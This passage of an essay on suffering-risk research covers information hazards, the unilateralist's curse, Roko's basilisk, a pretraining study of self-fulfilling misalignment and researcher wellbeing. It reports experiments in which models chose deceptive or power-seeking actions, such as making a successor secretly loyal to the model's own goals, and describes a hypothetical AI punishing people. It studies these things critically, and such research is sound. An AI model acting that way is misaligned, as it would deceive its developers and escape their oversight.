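The commenter also worried that Woods was falling victim to the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this name for a problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They may all want what is best for the world, but if each acts on their own judgement, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to be too optimistic.

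Suppose ten people have a text that would in fact do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If 50 people each decide independently whether to publish a text that should be withheld, and each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding correctly, the chance that at least one publishes it is 99.5 per cent.

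The judgements wouldn't be fully independent, because people in a small field read the same essays and talk to one another. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent however many people there were. But then consulting nine colleagues would be no better than consulting one.

Bostrom and colleagues take some of their examples from nuclear physics. By the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and told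 colleagues, which helped start the British project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, so if he was wrong to speak, he had misjudged the benefit of speaking and not only the harm.

People can partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by imagining that they are the only one of the ten who wants to publish and asking whether they would still trust their own judgement. The paper works this out for a model in which the true value of an action and each person's error in estimating it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. With four people, then, a text that looks only slightly beneficial should stay unpublished.

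The same error can occur in reverse. Suppose the text would do good, all ten people must approve it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The useful warning then has a 65 per cent chance of never appearing. A vote protects against both errors. If publication requires six of the ten, and they judge independently, a harmful text gets through only about once in 6,800 cases. But all ten have to read the text, and each additional reader could leak it.

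### What secrecy hides

Suppose a proposed safeguard has a serious flaw, and each competent reader independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of five colleagues would notice it is 41 per cent, and with 50 readers it is 99.5 per cent. Adding readers makes a leak more likely, but by the same arithmetic it also makes it more likely that someone will find a mistake.

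People in biosecurity, which tries to prevent natural and engineered pandemics, have complained about this problem in their own field. Critics in the effective altruism community argue that without open discussion and feedback, researchers can't understand the dangers in detail or learn which countermeasures work. Newcomers who don't know what they may say also have trouble joining in. The critics' proposals include a trusted person anyone can text to ask whether an idea is hazardous and where to discuss it, and a moderated online forum with restricted membership. Both would keep dangerous details from the public while letting more people check the reasoning.

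Secrecy harms s-risk research more than biosecurity research in one respect. A biologist who is wrong about a virus may find out in the laboratory, but most steps in an s-risk pathway can't be tested yet, so criticism is often the only check. Outsiders may also notice things that insiders would miss, as the atmospheric chemists behind the nuclear winter research did.

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. Many valuable reforms and discoveries began with someone who ignored the prevailing opinion. This history is good evidence about ordinary disagreements, where society can usually recover from one person's mistake, but weaker evidence about actions that could end in permanent catastrophe, because nobody would have survived such a catastrophe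 to record it.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of text in mind. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* discusses what moderators should remove from LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. It supports deleting explanations of how to build a pathogen that could kill more than 1 per cent of the population, but denies that criticism of government institutions during a crisis belongs in the same category. Most published s-risk work seems closer to the criticism than to the pathogen instructions. A description of how bargaining between AI systems might fail doesn't enable anyone to build those systems, whereas a tested recipe for training a spiteful model could help someone make one.

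### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about AI and suffering also took place on LessWrong. In July 2010, a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known they could help create it but hadn't. The threat was supposed to give people a reason to help now. It could influence only those who had heard of it, so if the argument worked, explaining it would put the reader in danger. Bostrom similarly points out that blackmail can't succeed while the victim doesn't know about the threat.

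Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post, and the site banned discussion of the subject for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills people who look at it. Journalists wrote about it, often focusing on the ban, and it reached far more people than an obscure forum post normally would. Most people who have examined the argument reject it, partly because once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they did before.

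Bostrom's general explanation for such failures is that people who discover someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and study it more closely. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

These cases show that a visible ban can backfire, but not how often secrecy fails, because nobody hears about the ideas that people successfully kept quiet. Roko's post was already public when Yudkowsky deleted it, and the deletion drew attention that a writer who never publishes would avoid. If moderators have to remove something, it is probably safer to do it without a public quarrel.

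### When the reader is a model in training

Woods is right that future AI systems will have been trained on text from the internet, but this may be a reason for caution as well as openness. Language models first learn by predicting huge quantities of text, a stage called pretraining. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive and threaten people, a model that is later told it is an AI might behave like them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

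Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile machines from fiction such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. These AI systems behaved well in the documents for one version and badly in those for the other.

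The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The team left the scenarios in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

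| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered. Even the model trained on millions of them showed no overall preference for the bad action. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover.

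Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining text also helped, which suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter flagged over 9 per cent of the text, including neutral discussion as well as portrayals of AI as a villain, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of warnings or of any other kind of writing about AI.

Companies also train their models further before release, to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model may need examples of bad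 behaviour in its earlier training before later training can easily target that behaviour. But when they added documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived the further training.

The study has clear limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The models were far less capable than those leading companies use, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of taking actions. The further training was simpler than a company's would be. The team couldn't afford to repeat each training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

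The main limit of the paper by Tice and colleagues as evidence about s-risks is its subject matter. It mainly covers deception, power-seeking, flattery, hiding abilities and protecting one's own goals, and describes no scenario in which a model threatens or inflicts mass suffering. The emergent misalignment experiments came closer, but those models learned from examples of bad conduct, not from reading about it. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment.

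One more essay about s-risks would probably make very little difference. The documents about bad behaviour amounted to about 5 billion tokens in the main part of pretraining, equivalent to half a million essays of 10,000 tokens each, and they raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points. But they covered many scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 short documents each. A single popular scenario could attract that many posts, articles and stories, and Roko's basilisk may have done so already. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed number of documents is enough to influence a model, regardless of how much other text it is trained on.

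If the results carry over, writers would do better to change what they publish than to stay silent. Many of the useful documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action, then rejected it and explained why. An author who describes how a negotiation between AI systems could end with one of them carrying out a threat could add a few paragraphs in which that system decides not to and gives its reasons. Researchers could test whether this works by training matched models on s-risk texts with and without such an ending, then giving the models a chance to make threats.

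### Choices about publication

Most writers on s-risks publish the general mechanism and leave out the details. The short sketches in Baumann's typology, for instance, contain little that would help an attacker or distress a reader. The general statement often has most of the practical value. An engineer who reads that a reversed sign could make a system seek the worst outcome can check for that error without needing a description of the outcome.

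Deciding which details to withhold is harder in experimental work, because other scientists need them to repeat the result. Tice and colleagues released their models and data, including the documents about bad behaviour. They reasoned that the harmful effect was modest and that anyone who wanted a misaligned model had simpler ways to make one. That reasoning would not justify releasing everything if an experiment found an easy and reliable way to make models cruel. The team could then publish the finding and the safeguard, and give the training data only to other researchers who explained why they needed it.

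Review before release means that more than one person decides whether to publish. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes how a group of scientific journals adopted such a system in the early 2000s, after two published studies raised fears that they could help people make biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The paper's slogan for people who disagree with a group's decision is "comply in action, defy in thought", so a researcher can keep arguing that a text is safe while leaving it unpublished.

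S-risk research has no comparable system that all its writers use, and the private discussions that the commenter recommended to Woods depend on whom a person happens to know. A small panel could do better if it included sceptics as well as worried people, decided by majority and had a deadline, so that it couldn't block a text just by failing to reply. It should also compare publication with telling the relevant people privately. To use invented numbers, warning the leading AI companies about a flaw might remove 5 per cent of a risk. Publishing the warning might remove 6 per cent, because smaller developers would see it too, but add back 2 per cent by helping attackers. Publication would then reduce the risk by 4 per cent overall, which is less than a private warning would. If the help to attackers added back only 0.5 per cent, publication would be the better choice.

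Some groups keep whole projects private, as the Center on Long-Term Risk does with much of its strategic readiness research. This gives the most protection against attackers as long as nothing leaks, but outsiders can't correct the work or build on it. Complete secrecy would also defeat some of the field's safeguards. A surrogate goal, such as making an AI system care about a worthless file, protects people only if extortionists know about it. Otherwise they will threaten something terrible instead of the file.

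## What the work does to the people who do it

A disturbing scenario might harm anyone who reads it, and its author usually spends the most time with it. Researchers who keep their work private also lose an ordinary source of relief, because they can't tell friends, or even a therapist, exactly what is troubling them. If the work makes people ill or drives them out of the field, that is a harm to weigh against its benefits, especially since the field is too small to lose many researchers.

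### A survey of people who work on enormous problems

The closest direct evidence is a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological self-help tools. His team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Each question got about 60 to 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

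Greenberg gave the main results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The median respondent picked six items from a list of psychological difficulties. Sixty-eight per cent had trouble switching off, 60 per cent had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's job), 59 per cent had experienced some burnout, 56 per cent felt guilt and 54 per cent felt anxious or worried. Just over half said the difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

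These figures may not describe the whole workforce. Respondents volunteered for a survey about psychological challenges, which would appeal most to people who had some. Suppose 300 people in a hypothetical community of 1,000 have burned out. If 15 per cent of them answer the survey, but only 5 per cent of the others do, 45 of the 80 respondents will have burned out, and the burnout rate will appear to be 56 per cent instead of 30. The figures could also be too low, because the most exhausted people may ignore surveys, and people who have left the field, though welcome to take part, are less likely to see the invitation. Even a random sample of 60 to 110 people would leave a margin of error of about 9 to 12 percentage points on the figure for switching off.

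Greenberg had no comparison group, and he gave no separate result for people who study s-risks, who might fare better or worse than people who work on pandemics.

A larger survey had more positive results. *positive effects of ea on mental health* reports that most respondents to the effective altruism community's 2022 survey said their involvement had a neutral or good effect on their mental health. However, people who had left because of bad experiences were less likely to answer. The question was also about involvement in the movement, which can bring friends and a sense of purpose, so someone could truthfully give a positive answer and still lie awake worrying about work.

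### Is it the subject or the job?

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had also talked to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They told her that newcomers often feel excited because they have learned something important and found a way to help. Later, some enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which they compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. Greenberg explained that this state prepares the body for drastic action, and that staying in it constantly is unhealthy. Someone who believes they could have spent every free evening working to prevent a catastrophe also has a reason to feel guilty about each one. S-risk researchers have another reason if they suspect that their project could backfire, even though contributing to a harm doesn't by itself make a person blameworthy.

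The rival explanation is that AI safety's long hours, few permanent jobs and fierce competition make people unhappy whatever they study. Those who favour this view compare Greenberg's results with surveys of early-career academics, most of whom don't study anything frightening. The surveys range in size from 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin to 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate).

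| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% have trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an imposter | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students, frequently |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of Berlin doctoral researchers, severely (during the pandemic) |
| Leaving | 45% have considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

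The questions differ too much for small gaps to mean anything. The last row is the most informative, because Greenberg also counted people who had only thought about working less. Academics seem at least as ready to quit.

One reply is that academia pays badly and trains far more people than it can employ. AI safety has more money, so if its workers are just as unhappy, the subject may explain why the extra money hasn't made them happier. But newcomers to AI safety don't have much job security either. People who run training programmes in the field expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many of them part-time or only a few months long. By one 2025 estimate, the field's organisations had only about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine such fellowships, more than a fifth had also done another.

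The two explanations overlap, because a belief in enormous stakes is one reason people accept temporary posts and work through weekends. Rodriguez admitted that she works hard partly to win other people's admiration. In a community that values people for how much good they do, ambition and concern for victims can both lead to long hours.

Conservationists, similarly, watch species and places they love disappear, and many also have low pay and insecure jobs. Vik Mohan, a doctor and conservation leader, says his colleagues try to do as much as the crisis needs instead of as much as they can manage. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that 27.8 per cent of the more than 2,000 conservation professionals in a 2023 study led by Thomas Pienkowski had moderate to severe distress. Pienkowski cautions that nobody has the data to say whether conservationists fare worse than the general public.

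Cuts to the American aid agency USAID in 2025 could help separate distress caused by job insecurity from distress caused by the destruction of nature. *From burnout to engagement* describes how the cuts led to immediate job losses across hundreds of conservation projects. Staff who lost their jobs and staff who kept them had been facing the same destruction, so a later difference in distress would probably reflect insecurity. For s-risks, one could compare researchers with colleagues at the same organisation who have the same contracts and hours but work on something less upsetting.

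### Secondary traumatic stress

Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress of any kind. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma-like symptoms, such as intrusive thoughts, fear and helplessness, in people whose work exposes them to others' suffering. An insecure contract might cause burnout, but it wouldn't cause secondary traumatic stress. So the 59 per cent who reported burnout to Greenberg weren't necessarily traumatised.

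Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone (2025), in *Understanding and supporting the mental health and professional quality of life*, measured both conditions in 254 British academics who study mental health, which can involve reading autopsy reports or talking to people in crisis. The academics rated ten statements about secondary traumatic stress from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), and the average total was 19.1, slightly under 2 per statement. On a matching scale for satisfaction with the work, the average was 38.1. Most therefore seemed to be coping, although one person's trauma score reached 42. *Do no harm*, the University of Bristol's policy summary of the study, stresses that the scores were similar to or higher than those of some frontline clinicians. That is consistent with a low average if most clinicians also score low.

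The team rescaled the scores so that one standard deviation equalled 10 points. Academics who used qualitative methods, such as interviews, scored 6.1 points higher on secondary traumatic stress than those who worked only with numbers. People who had experienced a mental health condition scored 6.4 points higher than those who hadn't. People without a permanent contract scored only 0.8 points higher than those with one, a gap that chance could easily produce, and their burnout scores were no higher.

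These results suggest that the material matters more than the contract, at least for trauma symptoms, but they are far from conclusive. Only 35 of the 254 had never used qualitative methods, and the comparisons didn't adjust for other differences between the groups. If people with a history of mental illness are more drawn to interviewing, for example, their history could explain part of the gap. A yes-or-no question about contracts also doesn't measure how much someone worries about finding the next one.

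Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Of the 165 people who had experienced a mental health condition, 29 said their research had contributed to it and 115 said it had not. Sixteen people said their research had contributed to thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

Terrorism researchers deal with more graphic material. *Understanding the Trauma-Related Effects of Terrorist Propaganda on Researchers* (Lakomy, 2023) combined a survey with an experiment. Most of those surveyed had suffered some mental harm from extremist content at least once in their careers. That is a low threshold, and severe reactions were less common than sadness, anger or trouble concentrating. In the experiment, some researchers viewed terrorist propaganda and others viewed ordinary internet content, while instruments recorded their gaze and skin conductance. Those who viewed propaganda showed more emotional instability.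 When gore appeared, their eyes went to the blood, the injuries and the victims' faces.

AI companies employ red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find harmful behaviour before the public does. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 South Koreans with personal connections to regional universities spent up to 45 minutes getting chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about such universities and the people who attend them. They rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, their distress rose by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart and feelings of shame.

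The experiment had no control group, so the effort of a demanding task could have caused some of the rise. It also provides little evidence of lasting harm, because the second rating came straight after the session and no participant reported sustained distress. However, the researchers had turned away applicants who seemed especially vulnerable, so an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly. Fourteen of the 20 participants said the session was too short. But people can find a task both upsetting and absorbing, so a researcher's eagerness to continue isn't good evidence that the work is harmless.

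### When the suffering is imaginary

S-risk researchers rarely see what they study. There are no photographs of suffering digital minds, and most published scenarios are short and dry. If the harm to researchers comes mostly from seeing faces and injuries, as Lakomy's results suggest, this work may be much less harmful than studying terrorist videos.

The best evidence on imaginary victims comes from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites in arguing for protecting red-teamers. Participants gave increasingly strong electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, in participants who could only exchange text with her. So people can feel some distress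 over a victim they can't see and know isn't real.

But the participants were inflicting the harm, while someone who writes about an s-risk is trying to prevent it. The two roles are closest in work on threats, where a researcher may have to think like an extortionist and ask which outcome would frighten the victim most. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that red-teamers similarly need an "antagonistic imagination" to do their job well. It warns that this can cause moral injury, which is distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. It also says there is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

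S-risk researchers also differ from Milgram's virtual participants in that they think the suffering might really happen. A horror novelist can remember that the story is fiction. For the researcher, believing it could happen may be more distressing than any image. One could test this by giving people the same short scenario, telling half that it is from a novel and half that experts consider it possible, and asking a week later how often they had thought about it.

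The huge number of potential victims may add less distress than one would expect. Hsee and Rottenstreich found that feelings barely respond to numbers, so a table with 10²⁵ victims could be less distressing than a page about one. The risk may therefore depend on the kind of modelling. Estimating a probability resembles the work of Bennett's quantitative researchers, who had fewer trauma symptoms. Writing a vivid scenario from a victim's point of view is probably the most dangerous kind, and it contributes the least to deciding what to do.

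### Sharing pain and wanting to relieve it

Psychologists distinguish empathic distress, which is taking on another person's pain and wanting to escape it, from compassion, which is warm concern and a wish to help. People who care about suffering may assume that they have to feel it themselves. The neuroscientist Tania Singer and the psychologist Olga Klimecki tested whether people can learn to replace empathic distress with compassion.

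*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* summarises one of their studies. Twenty-five women with no experience of meditation took a six-hour course in empathy, practised at home, then took a similar course in compassion. Another 28 took two courses in memory skills. After the empathy course, the first group felt worse when they watched videos. After the compassion course, they had more positive feelings, and the earlier increase in negative feelings shrank. The empathy and compassion courses also increased activity in different parts of the brain.

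This suggests that s-risk researchers who try to feel what the victims would feel may do harm without helping anyone. But the team didn't assign the women to the groups at random, and everyone in the first group took the courses in the same order. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time or from getting used to the task, although the memory group partly checks for this. The amount of practice at home was also unrelated to the results, which is surprising if practice causes the change.

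*Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a stricter test with 57 people. Every day for four weeks, everyone listened to a short biography of someone who was suffering. One group, chosen at random, also did about 20 minutes of compassion meditation. Another used a saltwater nasal spray that the researchers described as a hormone that increases compassion. The third group only listened to the biographies.

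Compared with simply listening, meditation increased the response to suffering in a brain region associated with warmth and motivation. Its advantage over the fake spray appeared only under a looser statistical standard, and the researchers concluded that expectations explained part of the effect. In a more recent randomised trial, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, two quite different app-based trainings both produced small to moderate gains in compassion, so the benefit may not depend much on which exercise people do.

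None of these trials followed people who work with distressing material for years. Compassion training seems worth offering to researchers who want it, but nobody should rely on it to make a harmful workload safe.

### What might protect people

Limiting exposure is the most obvious protection. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who check online posts for violence, abuse and other banned material. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) points out that few studies have followed them over time. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content was only weakly linked to harm, and the link could have been due to chance. Support from colleagues, good supervisors and control over one's work may matter more. But if nearly everyone in a study spends two to four hours a day on such material, the study can't show what one hour or eight would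 do. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress.

Limiting hours may help s-risk researchers less, because much of their material is in their heads and many people in related work can't switch off. Limiting how vivid the material is might do more good. Researchers could keep scenarios short and read a summary of an atrocity instead of watching footage when the summary contains everything they need for the analysis.

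More of Bennett's researchers wanted emotional support than had received it. In clinical supervision, a therapist regularly talks through the emotional effects of the work with a trained colleague; 12.8 per cent of the researchers had experienced this and 22.8 per cent wanted it. The gap was much wider for written well-being plans, which 4.3 per cent had and 41.3 per cent wanted. A debriefing at the end of a project was something 11.4 per cent had had and 35.4 per cent wanted.

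These answers show that researchers want support, but not whether it works. Researchers who had been trained in reflective practice or in managing their own well-being were more satisfied with their work, but had about as much secondary traumatic stress as everyone else. The training may not prevent trauma symptoms, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to take it, which would hide a benefit. Money may not be the first obstacle to providing support. Of 177 researchers who had written a grant application, 154 had never included the cost of such support, most often because they hadn't thought of it.

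Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that serves the effective altruism community, runs online groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It says participants reported a 20 to 30 per cent fall in symptoms of depression and anxiety, but there was no control group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway, and those who found the course useless may have left before the final questionnaire.

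Therapists may also need to adapt their methods. In cognitive behavioural therapy, anxious clients often weigh the evidence for and against a fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have already studied a danger closely and concluded that it is real. With s-risks the evidence is weaker, so some clients might find the exercise reassuring. But a researcher who can't sleep without believing that s-risks are unlikely will probably produce biased estimates. A therapist can instead work on how the client acts on the belief, such as by checking the news at midnight. The client can get this help without revealing a possible information hazard.

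People whose work is confidential can discuss the details with colleagues, which makes peer groups attractive. But a researcher's friends, employer and support group may all be the same people. Someone thinking of leaving may then keep quiet, because they could lose all three at once. Groups with members from several organisations would reduce this problem.

The evidence for letting people change topic is indirect. Bennett and colleagues cite interviews with eight research assistants on a suicide-prevention trial in New Zealand, who said it was important to know when to stop and walk away. In practice, this freedom depends on money and colleagues. In Scarlet Spark's *When Advocates Thrive*, a survey of 202 people at 87 animal advocacy organisations, only 21 per cent said someone could cover for them if they suddenly couldn't work. The figure could easily be lower in a field as small as s-risk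 research. Funders could help by letting researchers switch projects without reapplying. Some subjects are less distressing than others. For example, a researcher can work out how two AI systems should bargain without dwelling on what happens if bargaining fails.

Testing any of these measures properly would take more people than the field has. A trial needs about 128 people, split into two equal groups, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. S-risk organisations would have to join with larger AI safety groups, offer a measure such as clinical supervision to a random half of their staff, and offer it to the other half six months later. If they recorded which people worked on extreme suffering and measured trauma symptoms separately from burnout, they would also learn whether the subject itself does harm.

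## What modellers owe to readers, colleagues and possible victims

Employers who offer clinical supervision or shorter hours are trying to reduce distress, whereas Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought most people felt too little of it.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), Jonas argued that technology had outgrown traditional ethics. Aristotle and Kant could concentrate on how people treated those around them, because nobody in their day could ruin the lives of people centuries later. Human feelings haven't adjusted to this power. Fear stops people from doing things that would soon hurt them, but it does little to protect strangers in the distant future. Jonas concluded that we must deliberately imagine the distant harm and let it move us. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, quotes him on the duty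 to seek out fear "by an effort of reason and imagination".

He chose fear because people recognise evil more easily than good and disagree about it less. They also learn what they value by imagining its loss. He called fear an extremely useful first word but not the last one, so he expected people to go on to reason about what they had pictured. His main example was the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet, so applying his argument to s-risks extends it.

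Nobody can become afraid at will, so Ferguson says the duty to be afraid covers only using one's imagination, which people can partly control. A driver approaching a junction where they once nearly crashed can deliberately remember that day, whether or not they feel frightened.

An introduction to Jonas's essay *Technology and Responsibility* draws a more modest duty from his work, which is to seek knowledge that matches the power of human action. Reading a dry pathway analysis could fulfil this duty. Ferguson also suspects that Jonas underrated people's ability to respond to an argument without feeling strong emotion. For s-risks, the duty to know seems easier to defend than the duty to fear, because frightened people tend to neglect how likely a danger is, as in the electric-shock experiment.

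### Who has to look

Jonas called our emotional distance from future people selfish. The same charge could apply to anyone who finds s-risks too horrible to think about, since they spare themselves brief discomfort while the victims might face something far worse. Kahn accused his critics of similar squeamishness about nuclear war.

The charge is fair against a company director who won't read a warning because it might delay a product. The director profits from not knowing and could have acted on the warning. The charge is much less fair against a nurse who stops reading about digital torment after two pages because she feels sick. She gains a little peace of mind, and the victims lose almost nothing because she could have done very little for them.

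Jonas addressed everyone because he thought that each member of an industrial society contributes to the environmental danger just by living in it. S-risks from AI are different, because relatively few people design, fund or regulate the systems that might cause them. And even a duty that falls on a whole society doesn't bind each member to do the same thing. For example, a town ought to have a fire service, but most residents meet their share of that duty by paying taxes.

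One problem with this reply is that everyone can use it. If s-risk research needed 200 people and a million could do it, but each left it to the others, nobody would do it. In such a small field, this is a practical worry. But a shortage of researchers doesn't oblige any particular person to do the work. It gives funders a reason to make the jobs more attractive, and it gives people who would be good at the work and could bear it a reason to consider it.

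Ferguson criticises Jonas for not saying who should fear and how much. As stated, Jonas's demand seems to apply to children, people with hardly any power, and people for whom sharing emotions is unusually difficult. Ferguson suggests dividing the burden according to power, contribution to the harm and emotional capacity. On that basis, someone may refuse the burden for the sake of their health. Few moral views require a person to become ill for a small chance of helping strangers. A strict utilitarian might require it if the expected benefit were large enough, but a researcher who can't sleep is likely to do poor work and leave early, so the benefit would usually be small.

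Someone whose job includes preventing the harm has a narrower right to refuse to read about it. An engineer responsible for a system's goals can decline to read graphic scenarios, but somebody still has to check the code. An engineer who can't face the subject at all should tell their manager, so that a colleague can do the check.

### Readers

A frightened reader may give away money, change career or lie awake, so writers owe readers an honest account of how likely the worst case is. Jonas is a poor guide here, because he favoured prophecies of doom over prophecies of hope and considered whether an ecological crisis might call for Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads these passages as warnings in themselves, meant to frighten people into changing willingly before they had no choice. Marianna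 Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, thinks the noble lie defeats its own purpose, because people have to take on responsibility freely.

A writer can also mislead readers without lying, for example by describing an outcome for ten pages and mentioning in half a sentence that it is very unlikely. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), written by two s-risk organisations, includes a good test for this. It tells writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person would come away thinking the future is worse than the writer does. A writer who puts the chance of an outcome between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can give that range next to the description and say that it is a guess.

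The guidelines also discourage graphic descriptions unless the main point depends on them, because they can distort a reader's sense of probability and lead to rash decisions. An essay on whether artificial minds can feel pain may need one example of pain, while a paper on bargaining between AI systems probably needs none. A warning should come before any disturbing passage and name the subject without describing it. Readers should be able to skip the passage and still follow the argument.

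Some readers, such as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, need more care than a warning provides because they can get stuck on a possibility they know is remote. The worst texts for them are probably ones in which the reader's own thoughts or choices decide whether the reader suffers, as in Roko's basilisk, because there is always another thought or choice to check. Writers can avoid presenting readers as likely targets, and can say plainly that nobody has to keep watch for the danger personally. If a reader keeps writing to ask for reassurance, each answer may bring relief for only a few hours, so it would be kinder to suggest a therapist who treats obsessive worry.

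### Colleagues and junior staff

Scientists who experiment on people have to follow ethical rules such as the Declaration of Helsinki, which protects the participants. The University of Bristol's policy summary recommends similar protection for the scientists, with ethics committees assessing the psychological risk to researchers before a project starts. Many s-risk researchers work for independent non-profits, and those without an ethics committee would have to arrange an outside review.

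Informed consent would mean telling applicants what they will read, what harm it might do and what help is available. Confidential projects make this harder, but an employer can describe the kind of material without revealing confidential ideas. New staff can't know how months of this work will affect them, so a manager should ask for their consent again after a few weeks. Their consent also means little if they would lose their income by stopping.

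Junior researchers are in a weak position to complain. Three of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 research fellows went on to permanent jobs there, according to its annual report for that year. Every fellow who answered its survey gave the highest possible rating for how glad they were to have taken part. The fellowship may well have been excellent, but a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to hide distress, so an employer needs a way to hear about it that doesn't go through the people who do the hiring.

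The centre also asked its permanent staff each month how much they enjoyed being part of it. The average was 7.7 in 2021, down from 8.0 in 2019, but few people answered in 2021, and the question doesn't distinguish between disliking the organisation and having nightmares about the subject. Tracking sick leave wouldn't be enough either. The Bristol researchers found that academics with experience of mental illness were more likely to take sick leave to cope with distress from their work, while men were more likely than women to use drink or drugs.

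Ferguson's account of Jonas helps explain how a group can make this worse. When people tell a colleague that she ought to feel the fear they feel, they are partly asking her to fit in. In a small field, people can come to treat being upset as a sign of sincerity and taking a holiday as indifference to the victims. Managers can discourage this by taking holidays themselves and never praising anyone for enduring misery. Judging colleagues by their distress is also a mistake because distress is not evidence for or against their analysis.

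### People who want a different future

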